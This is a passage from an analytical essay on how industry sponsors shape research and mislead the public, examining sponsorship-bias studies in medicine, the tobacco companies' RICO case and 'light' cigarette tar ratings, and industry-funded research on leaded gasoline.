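A sponsor can therefore deceive deliberately even if every scientist is honest and every study is accurate. In the invented example, the sponsor would be doing so if it knew the product was harmful and picked the less sensitive methods for that reason. But it might instead believe the product is safe and think that the scientists who agree are the better ones, or its marketing department might renew the grants of anyone whose last study helped sales. In all three cases 33 percent of the studies report harm, so readers cannot tell from the published research which one happened.

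Holman and Bruner wanted to show that industry can bias a field without corrupting any researcher, and they leave open what the sponsor knew or intended. Some of the conduct they describe sounds deliberate. They write that the industry could survey the field and identify "whose research methods were most economically beneficial". Someone also had to decide to cancel Winkle's contracts after he reported the side effects. In the model, the company pays researchers whose methods exaggerate the drug's true success rate. A real company could do this on purpose only if it knew that rate.

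Still, a company can know that a method gives welcome results without knowing that the results are false. The drug companies could point out that respected cardiologists preferred the quicker test and that it cost much less. It would help to know which test a sponsor trusted when it had something to lose. If a company used the sensitive method for its internal decisions but paid outsiders to use the quicker one, it would have a hard time claiming that it had only backed the better science.

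### Evidence from sponsored research

Most of the evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine, where researchers usually disclose who paid for a trial. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, compared more than 8,000 trials. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27 percent more likely to find that a drug or device worked, and 34 percent more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Standard checks for poor methods did not explain the difference, and the sponsored studies were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. This fits the idea that sponsors work with competent researchers. But the conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies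 did, which the choice of methods cannot explain.

Sponsored trials may look better partly because companies test different drugs or compare them with weaker rivals. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023), a more recent systematic review, reduced this problem by comparing trials of the same treatment. It covered eight earlier studies with data on 2,725 trials and found no clear effect overall. The ratio of odds ratios, which is below 1 if commercially funded trials exaggerate the benefit, was 0.95 (95 percent confidence interval 0.85 to 1.06). In the studies that looked at whether the funder could have influenced the trial, the ratio was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), an average exaggeration of 12 percent. In those that looked only at who had paid, it was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17). *Association Between Commercial Funding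 and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues) reports preliminary figures from a larger project. Using about a fifth of the trials collected, it found a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) for commercial funding.

The 2023 comparison is a poor test of industrial selection. Its results seem to count against the idea, since the exaggeration appeared where sponsors could interfere directly and not where they had only paid. But reviewers usually group trials that measure the same outcome, which removes much of the variety in methods that a sponsor could exploit. And if a sponsor's favorite method spreads to the whole field, as it did with the heart drugs, funded and unfunded studies will be wrong in the same way. Roig-Loscertales (2026) is more skeptical, arguing in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* that nobody has identified a clear mechanism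 for a distinct funding bias or produced compelling evidence of one.

Incomplete disclosure is another difficulty. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* examined 500 studies of meat and health, of which 63 declared funding from the meat industry. Only 33 of those 63 declared a conflict of interest, and only three reported that the sponsor took an active part in the design or analysis. Industry involvement was unclear in another 99 of the 500.

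The economist Tamar Oostrom found a different explanation for psychiatric drugs in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), which compared trials of the same drugs against the same rivals under different sponsors. The antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by Effexor's manufacturer, but in only one of three others. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. The trials had similar designs and patients, at least in the ways Oostrom could measure. Most of the difference came from unfavorable trials going unpublished, and it shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Selection among honest methods doesn't explain this well, because someone who leaves a finished trial unpublished has usually seen the result. That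 person may still believe in the drug and regard the bad trial as a fluke.

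## What tobacco executives knew and how tar ratings misled

An executive who reads an unwelcome result and publicly says the opposite is harder to excuse than one who never saw it. When the US government sued the cigarette companies, much of the argument was about whether their executives had seen such results, and the judges had about fifty years of internal documents as evidence.

### From the Plaza Hotel to the 2006 judgment

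In December 1953, five tobacco company presidents met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed not to compete on safety. On January 4, 1954, the companies ran a full-page notice, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in newspapers across the country. They wrote that they believed their products were not harmful, that they put people's health before every other business consideration, and that they would pay for research by respected scientists. According to the Department of Justice, the companies had already documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke.

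The companies funded research through a joint body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. They also paid more than $600 million to the Tobacco Institute, a joint body that handled publicity, and their chief executives sat on the committee that had the final say over its statements. Company lawyers directed some of the Council's research, known as "special projects", to produce favorable results and expert witnesses for lawsuits. The companies then cited this work as if it were independent. This went further than industrial selection, because the lawyers wanted particular conclusions and the companies hid who had paid for the research.

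The government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under RICO, a racketeering law that Congress wrote mainly to fight organized crime but that also covers ordinary businesses. It was a civil case, so nobody could go to prison. The government had to show that the companies had run a joint enterprise through a pattern of crimes, here mail and wire fraud. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in a 1,682-page opinion, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. She ordered them to stop using words such as "light" and "low tar" and to publish corrective statements, which ran in 2017 and 2018. One manufacturer, Liggett, avoided these orders because it had already admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and had helped the government against the others.

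The D.C. Circuit upheld most of this ruling in 2009 and counted 108 racketeering acts in it. Each act was a mailing or an electronic transmission that helped carry out the fraud, and the law does not require the item itself to contain anything false. Some were press releases with false statements about health and addiction. Others were letters about money for special projects, or messages about nicotine between British American Tobacco and its American affiliate, Brown & Williamson. The companies had conceded 79 of the 108. The government needed other evidence to show that the people behind the acts meant to deceive anyone.

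### What reached the executives

In 1971 Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, denied in a television interview that cigarettes were a danger to pregnant women or their babies. Two years earlier Helmut Wakeham, the company's head of research, had given him information that contradicted this. The D.C. Circuit cited the interview as direct evidence that a company representative had knowingly made a false statement. It is one of the clearest examples in the ruling because it connects a named speaker to a particular warning. Cullman could have disbelieved Wakeham, but that becomes less plausible as the warnings add up. In 1977 a company lawyer told him that research jointly sponsored by the manufacturers had found that cigarette smoke causes emphysema.

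William Farone, who worked at Philip Morris as a scientist for 18 years, testified that he had never talked with a scientist there who said that smoking doesn't cause disease. He said that when he discussed the evidence with executives, they talked about how the company should respond and did not question the science. He also pointed out that Philip Morris had hired him in 1976 largely to help develop a less hazardous cigarette, which suggested to him that it knew its existing ones were causing disease. Judge Kessler found him credible, but he could speak from experience only about Philip Morris from 1976 on, so his testimony is weak evidence of what executives thought in 1954.

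William Kloepfer, the Tobacco Institute's vice president for public relations, warned its president, Earle Clements, in writing that the industry's basic position was open to the charge, and perhaps to a finding, that the industry was "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes". Clements had therefore been alerted to that possibility. The warning is not quite a confession, because a publicist may warn his boss about an accusation that he considers unfair.

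The Institute's response to a 1981 study is more damaging. The study had found a significant correlation between secondhand smoke and lung cancer, and the Institute claimed in advertisements and press releases that the study contained a statistical error. Judge Kessler found that industry consultants had told the Institute and two of the companies that the Institute knew at the time that the study was correct and contained no such error. If the consultants were right, someone at the Institute knowingly approved a false statement.

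### How the judges inferred intent

People rarely write down that they intend to deceive, so courts usually infer intent from the circumstances. The D.C. Circuit described a pattern that would justify that inference. For example, a company's research shows that smoking is addictive and the company accepts the finding in internal memoranda, but its chief executive, or someone of similar rank, says publicly that smoking is not addictive. The executive need not have received the memoranda. The judges thought that someone in that position would know what the company had learned about the main question facing its product, especially when it was planning products and advertising around the answer. Judge Kessler had written that it was "absurd to believe" that such senior people did not know their statements were false.

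This is more convincing for some speakers and topics than for others. A head of research who denied that smoking causes lung cancer almost certainly knew better, but a marketing executive asked about a technical result on secondhand smoke might not have.

The judges also wrote that knowledge of the dangers was so widespread in the companies that the executives had at least shown reckless disregard for whether their statements were true, which was enough for fraud. Fraud requires an aim to deceive, and recklessness is a lesser degree of fault than knowledge, but a common explanation for why it can be enough is that anyone who states something as a fact implies that he has grounds for it. If he knows that he has none and doesn't care, he is deceiving his listeners about that, even if he has no idea whether the statement is true. An executive who told smokers that nobody had proved any harm,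 and who had deliberately not asked his own scientists, could be guilty in this way. The judges therefore did not have to establish that every executive lied, since some may not have cared whether what they said was true.

Collective intent would have required even less. Suppose a cigarette company's chemist knows that the smoke contains a certain compound, its physician knows that the compound causes cancer, and its president, who knows neither fact, announces that the cigarettes are safe. Nobody has lied, because nobody has put the two facts together, but the company could be said to have known the statement was false if its employees' knowledge is combined. The D.C. Circuit called itself "dubious" of finding fraud in this way, but didn't decide the question because it thought Judge Kessler had also relied on what individual executives knew.

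### The companies' reply

The companies thought the judges had required too little of the government. In its opening statement at trial, the government said it would rely on the companies' collective knowledge and would not focus on whether a particular spokesman believed what he said, because that was "immaterial". Judge Kessler accepted at least part of this. The companies' *Response and Reply Brief for Defendants-Appellants* quotes her as holding that a company can be liable for what it collectively knew "even if it is impossible to determine the state of mind" of the person who spoke for it.

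R.J. Reynolds' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010) argued that the appeals judges had upheld the verdict by assuming that executives knew about their company's research and agreed with it. Although the judges called this an inference, the company said it was no different from automatically attributing the research to the executives. It compared the case with *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which involved an advertisement that conflicted with stories in the newspaper's own files. The Supreme Court held that the stories did not prove the Times knew the advertisement was false, because that knowledge had to be traced to the people responsible for publishing it. The company also pointed out that many of the disputed statements came from the Tobacco Institute, and that Judge Kessler had found that the manufacturers never told the Institute that nicotine was a drug thought to make smoking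 addictive.

The point about the Institute is good. Some of its spokesmen may have been sincere when they denied that nicotine was addictive. The comparison with the Times is weaker. A newspaper's files cover thousands of subjects, and an advertising clerk has no reason to search them, whereas the health effects of smoking were the most important question a cigarette executive faced.

The companies' central claim was that the courts had not found a single person who said what he believed to be false. This is hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's account of Cullman's interview, though the companies could fairly criticize Judge Kessler for seldom examining one person's beliefs at a time. The Department of Justice replied that she had expressly refused to find intent by combining different people's states of mind, and that the companies' lawyer had told the appeals court they were not challenging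 any of her findings of fact. R.J. Reynolds said it would have offered evidence of its spokesmen's beliefs if it had known this would matter. But the companies had opened their defense by promising to show that they genuinely believed their positions, so they already had every reason to offer such evidence.

Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris, had a better case than most. It had fewer than 40 employees and made no cigarettes. The appeals court upheld the verdict against it based on four letters in which a staff lawyer told two former Philip Morris scientists to honor their confidentiality agreements. Altria Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* asked the Supreme Court whether a company can have the intent that fraud requires without evidence that any particular person there had it. The government disputed the premise, saying that Altria's executives had attended meetings of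 the Tobacco Institute's board, paid for special projects and hosted a conference at which the companies planned how to deny the risks of secondhand smoke. The lawyer could have written his letters innocently while the people he worked for took part in the fraud.

The Supreme Court turned down all the petitions on June 28, 2010, without comment, leaving the fraud rulings in place, according to CSP Daily News' *Obama Administration Loses, Tobacco Industry Doesn't Win*. Declining a case does not endorse the lower court's decision, so Altria's question remains unanswered.

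### Executives who may have believed what they said

Some people on the industry's side were probably sincere, especially in the early years. The research committee's first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a geneticist who had long thought that cancer was largely hereditary. The British statistician Ronald Fisher, who took consulting fees from British manufacturers, suggested that the same genes might make people both smoke and get cancer. An executive in 1954 could believe such men when they said the case against cigarettes was unproven, even though the company had sought them out because they held that view.

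Executives seem to have found it easier to persuade themselves that smoking wasn't addictive than that it didn't cause cancer. In 1994 the writer Roger Rosenblatt interviewed several Philip Morris executives for *The New York Times Magazine*. One, Steven Parrish, said he had told his daughter that many people thought smoking was addictive but that he did not. This is better evidence of what he believed than a press release would be, though he was still talking to a reporter. In 1997 the company's chief executive testified that cigarettes, if addictive at all, were more like Gummi Bears. He said he ate Gummi Bears and missed them when he didn't, but was not addicted to them.

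Executives who denied that smoking was addictive could appeal to a real disagreement about the word. Until 1988 the US Surgeon General had used a narrower definition of addiction that did not cover smoking, and R.J. Reynolds argued that the companies had kept to that definition. Someone who associates the word "addict" with heroin users may sincerely feel that it doesn't describe his customers, or himself if he smokes. The D.C. Circuit rejected the companies' argument because they had used the narrow definition to suggest that quitting was easy. A 1982 Tobacco Institute press release had summarized testimony comparing attachment to cigarettes with attachment to tennis, jogging and hamburgers. Yet in 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel had written in a confidential memorandum that the company was in the business of selling "an addictive drug", and in 1974 a Philip Morris scientist told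 the company's president that calling smoking a habit did not adequately explain it. An executive who knew of such advice could still have persuaded himself that smoking was not addictive, but only with effort.

### What the smoking machine measured

The executives' statements about "light" cigarettes differ from their statements about cancer because they could point to an official measurement. Under the Federal Trade Commission's standard method, a machine held the cigarette and drew a puff of 35 milliliters over two seconds, once a minute, until it reached a fixed length of butt. A pad called a Cambridge filter caught the particles in the smoke. Technicians weighed what the pad had caught and subtracted the water and nicotine, and the rest was the tar rating:

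tar = total particles − water − nicotine

The machine smoked every brand in the same way, so its readings could be repeated and compared, but people smoke different brands differently.

Manufacturers could lower the tar reading by making a ring of tiny holes in the paper around the filter. Part of each puff the machine took was then fresh air from the holes, so it drew less smoke from the tobacco. In an invented example, each milliliter drawn through the tobacco carries 0.04 milligrams of tar, and half of the machine's puff is air from the holes. A smoker covers half the holes with his fingers, which reduces the share of air to about a third. He also takes two more puffs than the machine, each about a quarter larger.

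| | Puffs | Size of puff | Share drawn through tobacco | Tar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular cigarette, machine | 10 | 35 ml | All | 14 mg |
| Ventilated cigarette, machine | 10 | 35 ml | Half | 7 mg |
| Ventilated cigarette, smoker | 12 | 44 ml | Two thirds | 14 mg |

The rating has fallen by half, but this smoker gets as much tar as the machine drew from the regular cigarette, and he may not notice that he is smoking differently. The companies argued that people understand such labels, and know that they can still get plenty of fat from low-fat cookies if they eat enough. The D.C. Circuit rejected the comparison because smokers adjust their puffs largely without being aware of it.

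British American Tobacco knew by 1978 that most habitual smokers "compensate for changed delivery", in the words of an internal memorandum about its research from that year. The memorandum explained that smokers who switched to a lower-delivery brand would draw in more tar and gas to get the same amount of nicotine. If a brand delivers 14 milligrams of tar for every milligram of nicotine, someone who wants a milligram of nicotine will take in 14 milligrams of tar, whatever the rating. A smoker who switches to a brand with more tar per milligram of nicotine could therefore take in more tar than before.

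Trial evidence suggested that the industry knew by the late 1960s and early 1970s that low-tar cigarettes were unlikely to be healthier, and that for some time it understood compensation better than regulators did. Farone testified that his colleagues at Philip Morris, including his supervisors, tried to keep the company from publicly acknowledging compensation. Meanwhile, the companies marketed low-tar brands to smokers who were worried about their health or thinking of quitting.

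R.J. Reynolds responded by asking how "low tar" could be fraudulent when it accurately summarized readings that the Commission had approved. The Commission kept allowing companies to state the readings until 2008, years after health agencies had publicly described compensation. This would be a reasonable defense of the number itself, but the Commission had approved only factual statements of the readings, without any suggestion that a brand was safer. The labels also didn't summarize the readings reliably. Judge Kessler found that some "light" cigarettes had higher tar ratings than regular cigarettes from the same company, and that some had the same rating as the regular version of their own brand.

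### How much of this was designed

A company could have ended up with misleading cigarettes without planning to. Suppose it test-markets twenty low-tar brands. Some score low because they contain less tobacco or have such dense filters that they are hard to draw on. Smokers cannot get enough nicotine from these and soon go back to their old brand. Others score low because of air holes in the filter, and smokers who draw a little harder find them satisfying. The company drops the brands that sell badly and makes more like the ones that sell well. After a few rounds, most of its low-tar cigarettes deliver much less tar to the testing machine than to smokers, even if the company looks only at ratings and sales.

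This could explain much of the early history. A cigarette with holes in the filter does produce weaker smoke if people smoke it the way they smoked their old brand, and R.J. Reynolds noted that nobody disputed that low-tar cigarettes would be less harmful if smokers didn't compensate. Regulators also wanted people to buy low-tar cigarettes. In 1970 the Commission told Congress that publishing the ratings would encourage smokers who couldn't quit to choose brands with less tar and nicotine. An engineer who added ventilation holes in those years might well have thought he was helping smokers.

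Selection is a poor explanation for what came later. Judge Kessler found that the companies intentionally designed light cigarettes to make compensation easier. The Department of Justice lists the features they worked on, including the filter, the position of the ventilation holes, the porosity of the paper and the chemical form of the nicotine. Internal reports cited by the D.C. Circuit show that the companies also studied how to keep these brands appealing to addicted smokers while still advertising them as low in tar. A company doing that research no longer depends on sales figures to find the right design by accident. Even if the designs had come about innocently, the companies kept selling them as healthier after learning that they probably weren't.

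Judge Kessler ruled, however, that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. A company may have made it easy to compensate for the lower nicotine in its low-tar brands because it believed, perhaps correctly, that addicted smokers would not buy anything else.

It is harder to find an innocent explanation for Barclay, a cigarette that Brown & Williamson introduced around 1980 with a rating of one milligram of tar. Its filter had air channels that stayed open in the testing machine's holder but that a smoker's lips could squeeze shut. Rival manufacturers complained to the Commission, which concluded that smokers were getting several times the rated amount of tar and took Brown & Williamson to court. The rivals could evidently recognize a cigarette that performed well only on the machine, although they also sold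 brands with ventilation holes that smokers could cover with their lips or fingers.

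## Who measured the harm from leaded gasoline and what they believed

Rival manufacturers could catch Brown & Williamson because they had their own laboratories and smoking machines. Few people could check on the makers of leaded gasoline this way, because most of the evidence came from Robert Kehoe's industry-funded laboratory. The companies had little need to cheat on a test, so it is harder to tell whether they were lying or had come to believe their own research.

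### The deaths of 1924

General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey sold the additive, tetraethyl lead, through a joint venture called the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation. Scientists had warned them before the first sale. According to *ETHYL* (Kovarik 2005), the chemist Charles Kraus, who had worked on the compound for many years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". In October 1922 another chemist, William Mansfield Clark, told the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger near the ground on busy streets. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, then asked DuPont's chairman whether anyone had considered the danger to the public. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz) quotes the reply from Thomas Midgley of General Motors, who wrote that the question had received very serious consideration, although "no actual experimental data has been taken". The companies were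 still confident that nobody could detect lead on an average street.

In late October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and convulse. Of the 49 men in the tetraethyl lead plant, five died and 35 became seriously ill. Men had already died at a General Motors site in Dayton, Ohio, and at a DuPont plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, which the workers called the House of the Butterflies because so many of them saw imaginary insects.

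The companies blamed the workers for being careless. At a press conference on October 30, Midgley poured tetraethyl lead over his hands and said he was willing to do it every day. About a year earlier, he had taken a long vacation in Florida to recover from lead poisoning. He may have thought that one brief splash was safe, but he was trying to make the liquid look much less dangerous than he knew it to be. In a confidential report that Kovarik also cites, DuPont admitted that all three companies had already known that tetraethyl lead was extremely hazardous. DuPont engineers had visited the Standard Oil refinery the month before the deaths and found its precautions "grossly inadequate". This is good evidence that people at these companies knew about acute poisoning and misled the public about it.

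The companies also controlled the first study of exhaust fumes. General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to the fumes and asked it not to issue progress reports to the press, which might print "scare headlines". In 1924 the Ethyl Corporation obtained the right to approve the Bureau's papers before publication. The Bureau's staff avoided the word "lead" in their own letters in case of leaks. Their report, released the day after the fifth Bayway victim died, found little danger to the public. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, one of the country's leading experts on lead, objected that the Bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up, as it would on a street. In July 1924 a General Motors research director had told the American Medical Association that the study would find no danger, so the companies did not object to all early publicity, even if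 fear of unfair publicity was one reason they wanted a veto.

### The conference and the government study

Under public pressure, Ethyl stopped selling leaded gasoline in May 1925, and later that month Cumming held a conference in Washington. He said in his opening remarks that no federal law would let his agency control shipments of tetraethyl lead even if it proved harmful (US Public Health Service, *Proceedings of a Conference*, 1925). The agency had also lacked the money to study the additive, so the Bureau of Mines had studied it instead.

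Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" because it would save petroleum. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed. Kehoe, who advised the company, promised that if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, sales would stop "from that moment", but he said nobody should discard such a valuable product on the basis of opinion. The medical director of a New York hospital that had treated Bayway workers wanted Ethyl to keep its product off the market until someone proved it safe.

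Most of the health officials sided with Kehoe on this point. Henry Vaughan, the president of the American Public Health Association, said nothing in the statistics of large cities would justify a ban. The conference asked Cumming to appoint seven experts to investigate, using only public money, and to report by January 1, 1926 if possible.

*The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (US Public Health Service, 1926) explains that this deadline determined the study's design. The investigators did not have time to expose people to leaded gasoline and wait for the results, so they looked for men who had already been using it. They found such men in southwestern Ohio, where leaded gasoline had first come into general use, and divided 252 men into five groups.

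| Group | Men | Occupation | Contact with lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | City employees who drove for work | Ordinary gasoline |
| B | 77 | Utility employees who drove for work | Leaded gasoline |
| C | 21 | Garage workers and gasoline handlers | Ordinary gasoline |
| D | 57 | Garage workers and gasoline handlers | Leaded gasoline |
| E | 61 | Industrial workers | Lead hazard at work |

The doctors looked for dark specks in the men's red blood cells, measured the lead in their feces and tested the strength of their wrists, because lead poisoning can weaken the muscles that raise the hand. Group E, men who worked with lead every day, served as a check on the method. If the examinations found nothing in them, finding nothing in the drivers would be weak evidence that the drivers were unharmed.

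This was a sensible way to look for obvious poisoning, but it could reveal little about slower or rarer harm. The utility's cars had run on leaded gasoline only since July 1923, a little over two years. The men all had jobs, so the sample probably excluded anyone who had become too ill to work. If leaded gasoline had made one man in a hundred visibly ill in that time, the chance of finding no cases among the 134 men in groups B and D would have been 0.99^134, or about 26 percent. At one in a thousand, the chance would have been 87 percent, although one in a thousand Americans was then more than 100,000 people.

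The study also included no children. The Nation later put the number of young children with toxic exposures to lead from gasoline between 1927 and 1987 at about 68 million. The men who used ordinary gasoline lived in the same cities as the men who used leaded gasoline, so they breathed much the same street air. The investigators could compare higher and lower lead exposure, but they had no unexposed group.

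The committee found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline as long as its use was regulated. But it had observed small amounts of lead stored in the men's bodies, and it warned that this might eventually cause chronic disease, especially if the fuel became widespread. It said the investigation must not lapse and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress to fund it. A second conference, which Hamilton attended, adopted the report unanimously in January 1926, and sales resumed that summer.

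The government did not carry out the further studies. Kehoe wrote that the industry, not the public, should pay for more research because there was no evidence of immediate danger. The committee had given its approval on the understanding that someone independent would continue the research, but the companies took over that work and kept the approval.

### Kehoe's argument

Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors, had hired Kehoe in May 1924 to investigate the hazards in the factories. Kehoe was then an instructor at the University of Cincinnati. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes how Kehoe became director of the university's Kettering Laboratory and medical director of Ethyl at the same time. The lead industry built and equipped the laboratory, financed most of his research and paid all but one dollar of his annual salary.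 Kehoe told the university's president that the laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead for workers and the public.

He found some lead in everyone he tested, including factory workers who did not handle tetraethyl lead. He concluded that lead was a normal part of human life, which people had always absorbed from food, water and soil. This does not follow, because pollution can also put a substance in almost everyone's body, as soot does in a smoky city.

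Kehoe then showed that the body could cope with this lead. He measured how much lead volunteers took in and how much they got rid of, and found that in most circumstances the two amounts became equal. This is reassuring only if the amount already in the body is harmless. In a simplified example, a person loses 1 percent of the lead in his body each day. If he takes in 30 micrograms a day, lead will build up until he holds 3,000 micrograms, because 1 percent of 3,000 is 30. If he takes in 300 micrograms a day, it will level off at 30,000. In general,

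B = I / k

where B is the final amount in the body, I is the daily intake and k is the fraction lost each day. Intake equals loss in both cases, but one body contains ten times as much lead as the other.

Kehoe next argued that there was a threshold below which lead did no harm. He estimated that people could safely breathe air with about 100 micrograms of lead per cubic meter. In 1966 he told a Senate subcommittee that lead poisoning in infants and young children had not been found at levels under 80 micrograms per 100 grams of blood. The idea of a threshold was reasonable, since many substances have a safe dose, but his depended on defining poisoning as an illness that a doctor could recognize. A child who lost five IQ points and had no other symptoms would not count, and nobody would find such a loss without comparing large groups of children.

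Kehoe left it to critics to produce data showing harm. Nriagu draws on the historian Alan Loeb, who called this the "Kehoe rule" and pointed out that it suited Ethyl whether or not leaded gasoline was harmful. The company could go on selling it until somebody proved harm, and the public would bear any harm in the meantime. The industry also paid for most of the research that might have supplied the proof. As late as 1975, J. F. Cole, a defender of leaded gasoline, wrote that it was safe by the measurements then available, but admitted that nobody knew its effects where adequate measurements were lacking.

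The parts of the argument made one another harder to disprove. If lead in the body was natural, researchers had no reason to look for people without it. Without such people for comparison, harm that affected nearly everyone would look like normal health, and critics would never have the data Kehoe asked them for.

### Patterson's lower baseline

When some critics objected that factory workers in Dayton were a poor comparison group even if they didn't handle the additive, Kehoe went to rural Mexico to test villagers who lived far from the industry. According to an account by the physician Herbert Needleman, which Nedrelow summarizes in *Using ToxicDocs in the Classroom*, Kehoe found lead in both the villagers and their tableware but still concluded that it was a normal constituent of the human body.

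Defenders of leaded gasoline also pointed out that street dust in Columbus, Ohio, contained lead before anyone sold leaded gasoline there. That was a fair reply to anyone who blamed gasoline for all the lead. But people had been smelting lead and using it in paint, pipes and pottery for centuries, so lead that didn't come from gasoline could still be pollution.

A study can greatly understate lead exposure if its comparison group has also been exposed. Suppose that people untouched by industry have 0.2 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, the comparison group has 20, and garage workers have 30. The workers have 150 times the natural amount, but because the comparison group has 100 times the natural amount, the workers appear to have only one and a half times the normal amount, which seems like a minor problem.

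Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject through his work in the 1950s on the age of the Earth, which he calculated from lead in meteorites. Lead from the air, the water and his own equipment kept contaminating his samples, so he built an unusually clean laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals. In an ordinary laboratory, almost any sample could appear to contain lead because the laboratory itself added some.

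In 1965 Patterson published an estimate that Americans had at least 100 times as much lead in their blood and bodies as they would have had naturally. He put the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic meter. City air then contained more than 1 microgram, about 2,000 times as much. Kehoe's standard would have allowed about 100 times more lead than that city air contained. When senators asked Patterson what his figure meant, he said that people who wanted to sell lead would interpret the data differently from people who wanted to protect public health.

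Patterson inferred his natural levels from geochemistry, not from measurements of people who had lived before industry. In 1969 he and his colleagues reported stronger evidence: lead in Greenland snow had increased more than 200-fold since about 800 BC, with the steepest rise after 1940. None of this proved that typical levels were harmful, since in principle the body might tolerate a hundred times the natural amount. Proving harm required studies of health, such as Needleman's in 1979, which found that children with more lead in their baby teeth did worse on intelligence tests. But Patterson had shown that Kehoe's "normal" people were polluted, so their apparent good health was no longer evidence of safety.

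Herbert Stokinger, a former chief of toxicology at the Public Health Service and a close friend of Kehoe's, complained to the journal that had published Patterson. Nriagu describes the research that Patterson prompted as Stokinger's worst nightmare, but quotes a passage in which Stokinger calls it "necessary". This suggests that at least one person close to the industry did not think the matter was settled.

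### The dispute over alternatives

Historians who accuse the companies of deception often point to what the companies said about other fuels. In April 1925 Midgley told the American Chemical Society that, as far as science knew, tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could produce the desired results. Kovarik regards this as deceit, because Midgley had found other ways to prevent knock, including alcohol. The companies also had a financial reason to prefer lead. In 1923 Midgley calculated that it could capture 20 percent of the gasoline market at a profit of 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

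Midgley's statement was at best badly misleading. He could have meant that only lead worked in tiny amounts, whereas alcohol had to make up a substantial part of the fuel, but he did not explain this. Kovarik is less convincing about Kettering, whom he accuses of the same deception at the May conference. The transcript published by the US Public Health Service shows Kettering telling everyone there, including Hamilton and Henderson, that alcohols and some other fuels allowed high compression without knock. He said the problem was the great volume of ordinary gasoline. He may have exaggerated the difficulty of using alcohol, but he did not hide that it worked.

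Loeb has since rejected the idea that the companies suppressed alcohol fuel. The Business History Conference's *Annual Meeting Program* (2025) lists him as the presenter of *The Thing That Everyone Gets Wrong About the Leaded Gasoline Story Is the Story*. The abstract describes the industry's account as mythology and its critics' account as a "counter-mythology", and calls both unreliable. But Loeb thinks the companies intentionally falsified the history of their invention, at first to justify patenting discoveries that had relied on federal money and expertise. He also considers it a current misperception that the question of toxicity "was decided on the merits".

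Loeb says he bases these conclusions on new evidence arranged in strict chronological order. Chronology matters because a statement about alcohol in 1925 was a lie only if the speaker already knew it was false. But the abstract does not identify the documents, so it gives little reason to prefer Loeb's view on alcohol to Kovarik's. Even if Loeb is right about alcohol, that would not show that the companies were honest about health.

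### Private doubts and sincere belief

Rosner and Markowitz found better evidence of concealment in the letters of scientists who worked with the industry. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who had studied the additive for Ethyl, wrote in confidence that he was "convinced that there is some hazard" and that unprejudiced people should investigate it. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, privately agreed that it was wholesome to believe lead had no business in the human body, but feared that human progress could not go on under such restrictions.

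Hayhurst also deceived people about his position. He advised the Workers' Health Bureau, a labor group that opposed leaded gasoline, while consulting for Ethyl, and he secretly passed the group's criticisms to the government. He wrote an editorial supporting a claim of "complete safety" for the public, which the *American Journal of Public Health* printed unsigned, as if it were the view of the profession.

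These letters show that some of the industry's scientists took the risk to the public seriously, but not that they knew leaded gasoline would do widespread harm. Flinn said he did not know how large the hazard was. Hayhurst seems to have decided that the benefits were worth the risk. In the Model Penal Code's terms, this looks more like recklessness than knowledge, as does Midgley's 1922 letter, in which he reassured the government while admitting that he had no data.

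There are also reasons to think Kehoe was sincere. *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel*, by Sutton, calls the industry's claim that leaded gasoline posed no risk to the public an "error", and many doctors of the 1920s made the same mistake. They knew lead poisoning as a disease of painters and smelter workers, with obvious symptoms. Kehoe also made tetraethyl lead much safer for the people who handled it. In an unpublished manuscript, *Tetraethyl Lead*, written in 1959 or later, he admitted that the companies had begun testing too late to prevent the first deaths. He also described their later precautions, including abandoning a plan for service station attendants to mix in the additive from small cans, which would have endangered hundreds of thousands of people. He was proud that nobody in the United States or Canada had ever been poisoned while mixing it into gasoline.

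With that record, he could easily have thought he would have noticed if the public were in danger too. He wrote briefly in the manuscript that leaded gasoline was not appreciably more dangerous to users than ordinary gasoline, and left the question of city air to other publications. The manuscript reads like the work of someone who thought the problem was solved. It does not prove that he was honest, because he wrote it as the industry's doctor and acknowledged that one aim of its safety policy abroad was probably to avoid regulation.

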